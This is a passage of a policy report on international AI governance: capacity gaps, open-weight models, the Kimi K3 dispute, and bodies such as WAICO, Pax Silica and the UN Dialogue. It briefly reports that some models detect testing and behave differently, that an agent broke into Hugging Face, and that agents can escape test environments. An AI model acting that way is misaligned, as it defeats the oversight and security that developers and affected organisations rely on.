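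The UN has in effect chosen the third standard. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a 2025 plan to give every country an "irreducible minimum capacity" in skills, compute, data and models. The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 for countries that have barely begun to 4 for AI developers. A Global Fund for AI would lift a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years, and some others to tier 2. Even if the fund met these targets, most of these countries would remain far behind the developers.

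### Access without influence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as by their access to it. The panel uses "capacity" to mean infrastructure, talent, and a government able to understand and regulate the technology. Countries that rely on foreign models and clouds may gain access but lose control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs of the UN's Geneva dialogue also asked for "capacity, not access alone". The dialogue drew on the panel's report, so this is weak corroboration of the panel's view.

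Better evidence comes from places where the same technology had different effects. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Its accurate diagnoses saved patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. Forecasts of economic gains also depend on such conditions. Dunya News reports a World Bank claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over a decade, or roughly 0.4 per cent a year.

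Language is a clear case of unequal influence. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the panel estimates that over 1,000 of them now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Many of the others have few speakers, so the share of people left out is much smaller than the share of languages. Speakers of a poorly covered language may also pay more for worse answers. Developers charge by the token, and software trained on little Amharic text tends to split an Amharic sentence into more tokens than its English translation.

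Better coverage needs public data, but it is also reasonable for states to want control over their data. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls for states to treat training data as a "sovereign resource" and to benefit equitably from its use. If governments restrict or charge for text in small languages, however, developers may leave those languages out. A licence that is free for local and non-profit use but requires large companies to pay might satisfy both sides.

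The panel reports that models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests using examples mostly in widely used languages, and models do not always refuse similar requests in other languages. Safeguards can also miss local forms of misuse, such as mobile money scams in East Africa. The main comparison the panel cites dates from 2024, so the gap may be narrower in current models.

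Most governments, even in advanced economies, don't have the technical staff to keep up with AI, so they usually couldn't measure the gap themselves. Developers largely design the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The gap in testing is therefore between a few companies and nearly everyone else, including rich countries.

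Not every country necessarily needs its own testing institute. Many small states rely on foreign regulators to assess medicines, and they could also rely on foreign AI tests for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with biological weapons. But a laboratory in London is unlikely to test for scams in Luganda. Neighbouring countries that share languages could share the cost of such tests.

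### What a country gains from open weights

A government that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers, so medical or tax records never have to leave the country. Its engineers can train the model further on local languages and laws. Nobody can revoke access, which became much more attractive after the United States cut off Anthropic's newest models in June. Open weights also help with testing. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, a promising method that outsiders can apply to a closed model only if the developer gives them unusually deep access.

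But the country does not get the training data, so it cannot fully check what shaped the model or rebuild it. It does not get chips either. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of this summer's dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of fast memory just to load, or 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The minimum of 350 chips in the earlier example would hold ten copies. Many public services can manage with much smaller models, and Cameroon is testing one for its civil servants. But a country that wants the next version of a frontier model must wait for the developer to release it.

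Open weights also make misuse harder to stop, because developers cannot see or prevent someone removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The panel considers developers' control over closed models "currently insufficient" too, but they have almost no control over open ones. It also finds developing countries more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer defences. The countries that benefit most from open weights may therefore also be harmed most by them.

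Open models also help defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, in its response. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from Shanghai's World AI Conference, adds that an American proprietary model had refused to help with the defence. The refusal shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but one incident cannot settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models.

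Another worry is political bias. In *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) found officials in Geneva wary of Chinese models that do not disclose their training data and that follow Beijing's line on sensitive subjects. An agency that studied chip policy with a DeepSeek-based assistant might absorb China's view of Taiwan without noticing. Western models have biases too, and open weights at least let users try to correct a model's biases. That takes testers who know what to look for, so this advantage of open weights also depends on the capacity to test.

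### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched K3 on 16 July 2026 but held back the weights until 27 July. Until then, developers could not inspect or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that demand was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days.

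On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which it is not allowed to buy, and had used others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

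The claim about chips is plausible, since Chinese practitioners told Graylin that frontier training in China still relies largely on chips of this class, which developers access through partners abroad. It is less clear whether Moonshot broke the law. Buying the servers would be a violation, but the US rule on remote use of chips took effect only in November. Because of the June shutdown, the public had access to Fable for only about 18 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine K3 in that time, but hardly to build most of it.

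*Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state-backed media described the accusations as part of an American effort to contain China's open-weight AI. Much of the American industry also defended open models, in a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but denied that open weights alone make security easier. He also warned that China could overtake the United States and gain a lasting military advantage. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

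A US ban on Chinese models would have achieved little. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that developers elsewhere would have kept using them while American researchers lost access. Chip restrictions are a greater threat to poorer countries that want to use K3's successors. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot needed American chips and an American model to make K3, so Washington could slow the supply of free Chinese models without banning any of them.

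### Whether the releases will continue

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish weights. DW explains that American limits on advanced chips led them to concentrate on open models that were "good enough". A company that cannot serve all its customers also loses less when other firms host its model. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, intends to keep its models open, and President Xi Jinping praised open source in Shanghai in July.

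Some signs suggest that Chinese developers may release fewer of their models openly. Alibaba has kept some of its models more closed, which leaders of other laboratories described as a business decision. Most of the growth in Chinese developers' revenue now comes from users abroad, and every foreign company that hosts a free copy of their models competes for those users. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve all its users itself, it will have less reason to give its next model away.

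Government policy may also change. The laboratories were confident despite press reports in July that Beijing was considering restrictions. Graylin suggested that officials might not have told the laboratories, might disagree among themselves, or might have something narrower in mind than closed weights. The draft export controls of October fit the last explanation best, because they would require licences for some new open releases but not prohibit them. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the same collection, sees openness as a long-term Chinese commitment that includes know-how and infrastructure as well as weights. If that is right, Beijing could restrict weights and still call its policy open.

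None of this affects the released weights of K3, which a ministry can still choose today, but it would be risky for the ministry to rely on free successors being available in 2028.

### Pledges and deliveries

The offers of help are easier to compare when promises and deliveries stand side by side.

| Offer | Money | Places | Hardware | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund on AI | Target of $3 billion | Number not set | Amount not set | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
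| China's training offer | No budget announced | 5,000 over five years | None | Announced in July 2026 |
| American AI Exports Program | Buyers pay, possibly with US loans | None promised | Chips and data centres for sale | No published total found |
| Europe's JUPITER supercomputer | About €500 million | Not a training scheme | About 24,000 Nvidia chips | Running since 2025 |
| Brazil's AI plan, foreign partnerships | No separate figure | 100 joint research projects | No figure | Support under way |

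The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a Global Fund, and in 2024 member states asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance such efforts voluntarily, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, António Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. Split equally among 100 countries, the fund would give each $30 million, enough to train people and buy a modest computing cluster but not to build a frontier model.

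Even $3 billion may be optimistic. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and has more than two decades of results, received pledges of $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2028 against a target of $18 billion. If the AI fund raised the same share of its target, it would receive about $2 billion. The 2025 plan also suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year at the higher rate would require donations on $2 trillion of transactions a year, and nobody could compel the platforms to take part.

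China's offer is more definite but small. It is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) calls the places "specialized", but their value depends heavily on whether each is a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory. Training a thousand engineers a year to adapt and test models would be a substantial contribution.

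The American programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, models and software to foreign buyers. Capelouto reports that the administration prefers to share with allies and partners it trusts. Buyers may well get better technology from the programme than from any aid scheme, but it offers little to countries that cannot pay or that the administration does not trust.

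Regional computing projects have produced the most hardware so far, though in a region that was already rich. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that countries pool computing resources. It mentions the European and Brazilian plans, as well as an African initiative that develops models in local languages and charges in local currencies. Charging in local currency matters because a fall in the exchange rate can otherwise double a university's computing bill overnight.

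### When help creates dependence

If a donor withdrew, the recipient would keep downloaded weights and any trained engineers who had not emigrated. It would lose free credits for a foreign cloud service. Chips in a local data centre would keep working for some years, but only if local staff could run them and someone still supplied spare parts and software updates.

A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers begin with promises of partnership and end in "dependency on Chinese infrastructure". The warning is reasonable, but it came a month after Washington cut off its own allies. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that civil society groups from developing countries blame companies from both powers. A country can also become dependent through technical standards, because once it has adopted one supplier's formats for its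 data and tools, switching may be too expensive even if the supplier never threatens anyone.

Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, and the country is trying to avoid a similar dependence in AI. Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of its ICT commission, is developing a national model that local start-ups can build with either American or Chinese AI. Keeping both options open takes more work at first, since engineers have to learn and test both, but it gives Tanzania a credible way to leave either supplier. Regional compute provides less independence. The JUPITER supercomputer lets European researchers work without foreign cloud companies, but its chips come from Nvidia, and Europe would need an American supplier's cooperation to replace them.

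## Institutions that claim to be inclusive

Most governments will never design a voting rule for AI governance and can only choose among bodies that others have built. Their options grew quickly in 2026. In about six weeks that summer, the UN held its first AI forum for all 193 member states, 29 countries signed a treaty to found an organisation in Shanghai, and a US-led group admitted ten new members.

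Five questions help to compare such bodies: who may join, who makes the decisions, who sets the agenda, who provides the funding, and whether the decisions bind the states and companies that build frontier models. A vote is of little use to a country whose main concern never reaches the agenda, and officials who depend on one donor will hesitate to displease it. If the decisions aren't binding, a body could do well on the other four questions and still change nothing in the laboratories where most of the risk begins.

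### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the UN's scientific panel. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and companies, universities and civil society groups attended alongside governments. Participants discuss set themes but do not vote, and the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarise the discussion.

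The organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is not very surprising, since each state counts once at the UN, and most states have no frontier developer to regulate but badly need engineers and chips. The organisers gave each subject its own plenary session, which avoided a quarrel but did not require anyone to say which should come first when money is short.

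The number of submissions is weak evidence of influence. An organisation needs staff to write a submission. The Assembly's resolution had also already listed the subjects for discussion, so submissions could change the emphasis more easily than the scope.

Washington sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, rather than a minister, and she spoke about adoption and economic growth. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) relays a Reuters account of the meeting, in which the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs and the Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good. The European Commission's representative wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

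Brookings later hosted a private discussion of the summer's meetings, where several participants described the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and could not see what would follow from it. The second criticism is hard to answer, because the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel's members serve until 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will keep reporting after the forum meant to discuss its reports has closed. The New York session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies, so governments will have an obvious occasion to extend the Dialogue.

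### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), a summary of a Caixin report, places it outside the UN system. WAICO therefore differs from what the sixteen societies had asked for in April, which was an institution within the UN framework.

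The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he also said in the speech that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO has fewer than 40 members, so it cannot yet provide that.

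Accounts of WAICO's membership differ. The only complete list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. The list places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
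| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms all eight later signatures. Omirgazy's *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), in The Astana Times, names Egypt and Qatar among the first signatories. That is probably a mistake, because SESEC's list of first signatories reaches 29 without them. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC names.

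According to TNW, 10 of WAICO's 29 original signatories are African. That is 34 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of the UN's members. These figures contradict the complaint by participants in the Brookings discussion that WAICO had "few African participants". The complaint is fairer if it means that most African states have stayed out, as 41 of the 54 had not signed by the end of July.

Neither India nor any G7 country has joined. Ordinary population figures suggest that the 37 states have about 40 per cent of the world's people, less than the "nearly half" in a Chinese estimate reported by SESEC. More than two fifths of those people live in China.

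Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the founding agreement article by article. Any state may join under Article 10, and the agreement's only condition is approval by the Council, in which all members sit. Magliveras expects that the EU will never be interested in joining because it already has binding rules of its own. This seems a poor explanation, since those rules did not stop the EU from joining the American-led Pax Silica in June.

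The Council decides by consensus. If its members cannot reach it after every effort, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 countries ratify, the Council will need 26 members to hold a meeting, and if exactly 26 attend and vote, 18 can pass a decision. If all 38 attend and vote, a decision takes 26 votes, so any 13 members can block it. China has one vote and no veto, a much weaker formal position than the United States holds in the International Monetary Fund.

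(Magliveras puts the minimum at 13 votes for the original 29 members, but two thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then start work with very few members. That worry is reasonable, because three members could elect the first chair and approve the financial rules before the other 35 countries had a vote. Magliveras also worries that one country's vote could settle a matter when only two of the three members met, but both would have to agree unless one abstained and abstentions did not count.

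China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. There is no sign that two other countries have ratified it, so the agreement is apparently not yet in force. There is also no record of a Council meeting. Kazakhstan has offered to host the first one in Astana, along with a regional office for Central Asia.

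Money may matter more than votes in WAICO. Members will pay according to a scale modelled on the Universal Postal Union's. The Union, the UN agency for international mail, puts countries into ten contribution classes and has a cheaper one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn income from joint projects, and it may take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. One of its functions is to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and China is the main supplier among its members. A Chinese cloud company could therefore help to fund the organisation that introduces it to customers. The Council could refuse the money, though its poorer members might well prefer a larger budget.

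Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees WAICO as a bet that developing countries will be drawn to it because they cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not build. Schaefer thinks the offer is better than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, which mostly did poorly, but wants to see a wider range of members before calling it a success. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of cultural diversity before its politics. Costigan's example is a language model that Taiwan is building with its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, and that Beijing seems unlikely to support.

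### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

Pax Silica is the State Department's attempt to secure supplies of chips, AI hardware and minerals from countries it trusts. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. They were Kazakhstan, the EU, three EU members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, so the governments that host Nvidia, ASML and TSMC now all belong to Pax Silica or endorse its principles.

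The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". Its aims include policies that favour innovation, support for start-ups, more investment in research and wider access to computing infrastructure (Raimbekova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation*). Raimbekova mentions no funding amounts or deadlines.

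The June directive against Anthropic was still in force when 34 governments signed a statement about opportunity and trust, so the United States was withholding its best AI from them. According to Brookings, many signatories wanted reassurance about their access to it.

Participants in the Brookings discussion also asked what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has published no framework or plan. The State Department has invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, up to $150 million in total, for a system that would track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Panama's ports and customs will test it first. The maximum total is less than a third of what Europe's JUPITER supercomputer cost, although participants expected more money to follow.

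Pax Silica does not claim to include everyone, so criticising it for leaving countries out would be unfair. A better criticism is that its smaller members seem able to influence very little so far.

Pax Silica may have closer ties to the frontier developers than any of its rivals. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Washington Model", a set of voluntary rules for safe AI development, at the White House. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion piece, treats these rules as Pax Silica's contribution to norms. If that is right, the group least interested in universal membership has come closest to getting promises from the most important companies, though the companies can drop those promises at any time.

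### The G7 and the AI summits

At the G7 summit in Evian in June, France seated executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral with the leaders at a working lunch for the first time. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in discussions as partner countries. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on children online that calls for age-appropriate AI systems and joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse.

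Their texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own 2023 scheme under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks, although officials had updated its reporting framework only a month earlier. Governments can easily agree on children's safety. Discussing the Hiroshima reports would have led to harder questions about what companies do before they release a model, with several of those companies present.

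The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with a small group of governments and a focus on severe risks. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The guest list and the subject have changed with each host. Before the New Delhi declaration appeared, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped for more than 80 signatures, according to Common Dreams (2026). The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control", and Common Dreams inferred that the United States would not sign.

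More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, eventually endorsed the declaration. It calls for secure and trustworthy AI and for sharing the benefits widely, mostly through voluntary projects such as a charter on spreading access to AI. A year earlier, in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign a statement on inclusive AI. The United States evidently objects to being bound, but it can accept a nonbinding text.

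*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that more countries now take part, but the series still has no permanent secretariat and each host sets the agenda. It recommends a permanent secretariat and two tracks of participation, with separate technical meetings so that a large public event does not crowd out work on frontier AI. Two tracks would be less equal than one, but they might be more honest, because a summit with 80 delegations already does its detailed work in smaller meetings and nobody currently has to explain who is admitted to them.

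### The five questions answered

| Body | Who may join | Who decides | Who sets the agenda | Who pays | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | Nobody, as it only discusses | The General Assembly and the co-chairs, after consultation | Mainly the UN's existing budget | No |
| WAICO | Any state the Council approves | The Council, by consensus or two thirds | China so far, later the Council | Members, plus donors the Council approves | No |
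| Pax Silica | Governments acceptable to Washington | No published voting rule | The US State Department | Mainly the United States | No, though six American companies have accepted voluntary rules |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU, with invited guests | The leaders, by consensus | The country in the chair | Mainly the host | No, reporting is voluntary |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Each government, for itself | The host | Mainly the host | No |

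As the last column shows, no country has yet gained a say over frontier AI by joining any of these bodies, because the bodies have no say over it themselves. The EU can fine a developer under its AI Act, but that power comes from its large market and its own law.

On paper, WAICO gives small states the most say. Lesotho's vote in the Council will equal China's, whereas the UN Dialogue has no votes. Magliveras thinks the Council could one day adopt binding rules. Even then, China would be the only member with developers near the frontier, so WAICO could affect the leading American models only indirectly, for example by setting technical standards that its members required of every supplier.

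Equal votes may also count for little when one member provides the headquarters, the technology and perhaps much of the money. SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards. The answer could become clear fairly soon. The equal votes have a real effect if the Council appoints a secretary-general whom Beijing did not choose, or adopts a standard that Chinese companies dislike.

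### Kazakhstan in both camps

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership statement in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Alekeyev believes that Kazakhstan is the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica, and the membership lists support this. Pax Silica has 23 member states, excluding the EU, and WAICO has 37 by SESEC's count. As a rough benchmark, if both had drawn their members at random from the 193 UN member states, they would share about four (23 × 37 ÷ 193) rather than one. Geography explains part of the gap, since Pax Silica looks for countries with chips or minerals and WAICO for developing ones, but these are recognisably two blocs.

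Looser forums have a much more mixed membership. Brazil and Kenya signed the WAICO agreement a month after joining the G7's discussions in Evian. The presidents of Kazakhstan and Togo sit with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic on the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members that the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July. Governments divide into camps mainly where membership might bring chips, money or standards.

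Kazakhstan has practical reasons for belonging to both. It developed its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, and its teachers use AI under licences from OpenAI. Its new AI law requires owners of AI systems to label synthetic content, and the most popular systems are American, so the government needs US companies to cooperate. Kazakhstan also has energy and minerals that both sides want. Alekeyev thinks the government offers Washington a platform for its norms and Beijing an institutional presence. In November, Kazakhstan promoted its own agenda at a security meeting it hosted with the king of Jordan.

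This freedom may not last. Alekeyev cites an August Reuters report about a draft State Department letter to 35 partner countries, which warned that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with rival frameworks. The department had not sent the letter by early November and could still change the wording. Even unsent, the draft shows how insecure a middle position is. Kazakhstan can belong to both groups because neither group's leader has yet made it choose, and most countries have less bargaining power than Kazakhstan.

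### One institution or many

The five bodies described here are only a sample. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same problem, with none in charge of the others. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, describes global AI governance as a regime complex and adds that most of the more than 1,300 AI policies in the OECD's records are non-binding frameworks.

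Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main arguments for and against a central institution in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which compares AI with older subjects of international agreement such as trade and the environment. They argue that a central institution would have more political weight and would avoid duplicated work, but might be slow, and hard to repair if badly designed. It would also struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership, because each additional demand gives some country a reason to stay away. They conclude that a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation depending on its design, and that the details of that design matter more than the principle of centralisation.

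Coordination is the best argument for a single body. Suppose one country counts every escape of an AI agent from its test environment as an incident, and another counts only escapes that do damage. Nobody can then add up their figures or tell whether escapes are becoming more common. Even within one country, New York and California have already had to coordinate their definitions for this reason.

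Small states also benefit from fewer meetings. On 7 July 2026 the UN Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum were all in session in Geneva. Holding them in one city saved on flights, but a delegation of two still had to miss at least one. The conference in Shanghai opened ten days later.

Having several forums to choose from favours powerful states. Suppose four bodies could each adopt a rule, and a government has a 40 per cent chance of getting the wording it wants in any one of them. If it can negotiate in only one, its chance is 40 per cent. If it can negotiate in all four, and the results are independent, its chance of getting that wording in at least one is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. It can then treat the favourable text as the one that counts. *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist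 George Downs, argues that powerful states encourage fragmentation partly for this reason. Weaker states need lasting coalitions to have any influence, and these are difficult to build across many narrow forums.

Both powerful and developing countries have used forum shopping, however. In the 1980s the United States moved the negotiation of patent rules from the UN's intellectual property agency to trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries later used the World Health Organization to press for exceptions for medicines. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also accept that forum shopping is sometimes beneficial. China founded WAICO because it was dissatisfied with existing forums, and Kazakhstan gets attention from two great powers because each wants members for its own forum.

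How fast these institutions move seems to depend less on how many members they have than on how much those members commit themselves to. Speed is usually given as a reason to have many small bodies, and the record of 2026 partly supports this. Governments agreed in September 2024 to hold the UN Dialogue, which first met 22 months later. WAICO took a year to get from a speech to a signed treaty and is still waiting for ratifications. Pax Silica reached 24 signatories in little more than six months, but its members promised almost nothing, which makes joining easy. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, the first binding one, is at the other extreme. It opened for signature in September 2024, but fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026, according to Magliveras, and none had ratified it.

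Several forums are also more resilient than one, up to a point. If the UN Dialogue were the only forum and the Assembly let it lapse after New York, governments would have nowhere to meet. With five forums, losing one matters less. But they could fail together, because the same two governments can weaken nearly all of them. If the United States stopped attending, it would hurt the UN Dialogue, the G7 and the summits at once.

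Later writers mostly ask which design is feasible rather than which is best. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), consider a powerful new central institution unlikely while the great powers compete, and recommend strengthening the existing weak bodies and the links between them. One speaker in the Brookings discussion compared the UN's role to that of an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players. A coordinating role would suit the Dialogue, whose programme in Geneva already included a session on connecting the various dialogues, but participants would remain free to ignore its coordination.

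A sensible division of labour would centralise only the tasks that need everyone's participation, such as agreeing on a definition of an incident and keeping a list of contacts for when an AI agent breaks into a foreign server. These tasks cost little and don't require any country to give up its own policy. Work on training, computing and regional languages can stay with whichever bodies do it well.

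Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to persist and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves. The signs so far conflict. The WAICO agreement includes a commitment to promote convergence with the UN's process, and Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, defends the new organisation on the grounds that AI governance is too fragmented, although founding it adds another body. The State Department's draft letter is a sign of further fragmentation. Overlapping institutions can coordinate through the countries that belong to several of them, and weaker states benefit from the overlap because they can compare offers. If Washington sends the letter, or Beijing answers with a condition of its own, the world will lose much of the benefit of having many institutions while the drawbacks remain.

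## Whether an inclusive agreement is feasible

No existing international body can bind the companies that build frontier models. The sixteen societies want a UN institution that would govern AI for everyone. Critics usually call such plans unrealistic, but they may mean either that nobody could make the institution work or only that the governments whose signatures matter most do not want it.

### What "feasible" means

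The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish between these objections in *Political Feasibility* (2012). Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints, which rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as a shortage of money or a constitution that makes treaties difficult, only make it less likely and may change. Among outcomes that the hard constraints allow, they call one more feasible than another if an agent who tried to achieve it would be more likely to succeed.

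A treaty's feasibility is its chance of success if governments attempt it, which can differ greatly from its overall chance of coming about. Suppose the United States and China are 5 per cent likely to attempt a treaty on training AI, and an attempt would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Suppose they are 90 per cent likely to attempt a treaty against AI-written propaganda, but an attempt would succeed only 3 per cent of the time. Each treaty has roughly a 3 per cent chance of coming about, yet the training treaty is twenty times as feasible. Its supporters need to persuade both governments to try, whereas supporters of the propaganda treaty need a method that nobody has invented.

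The philosopher David Estlund argues that people's unwillingness to do something does not excuse them from doing it. A president's refusal to sign a treaty, for example, does not mean that signing is impossible. But a government is made up of many people, and some can block what others want to do. A US president who wants a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so a reluctant Senate limits what the president can achieve, even though the United States as a whole could ratify the treaty.

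Part of the April call conflicts with a hard constraint, because a rule cannot bind every country on a subject and also leave each country free to choose its own policy on it. The societies would have to give up national paths wherever they wanted common rules.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

An agreement also has to last. No court can compel the great powers, so it must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers keeping it to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how large such agreements can become, with discouraging results.

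Suppose that a state that restrains its AI developers loses 3.5 units of benefit but makes every state, including itself, better off by 1 unit. A state that acted alone would lose 2.5 units overall. If n states restrain their developers, each of them gains n − 3.5 units, while every other state gains n.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to a member that leaves | Does the group hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
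| 3 | −0.5 | 0, as the other two stop | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, as the other three stop | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, as the other four continue | No |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9, as the other nine continue | No |

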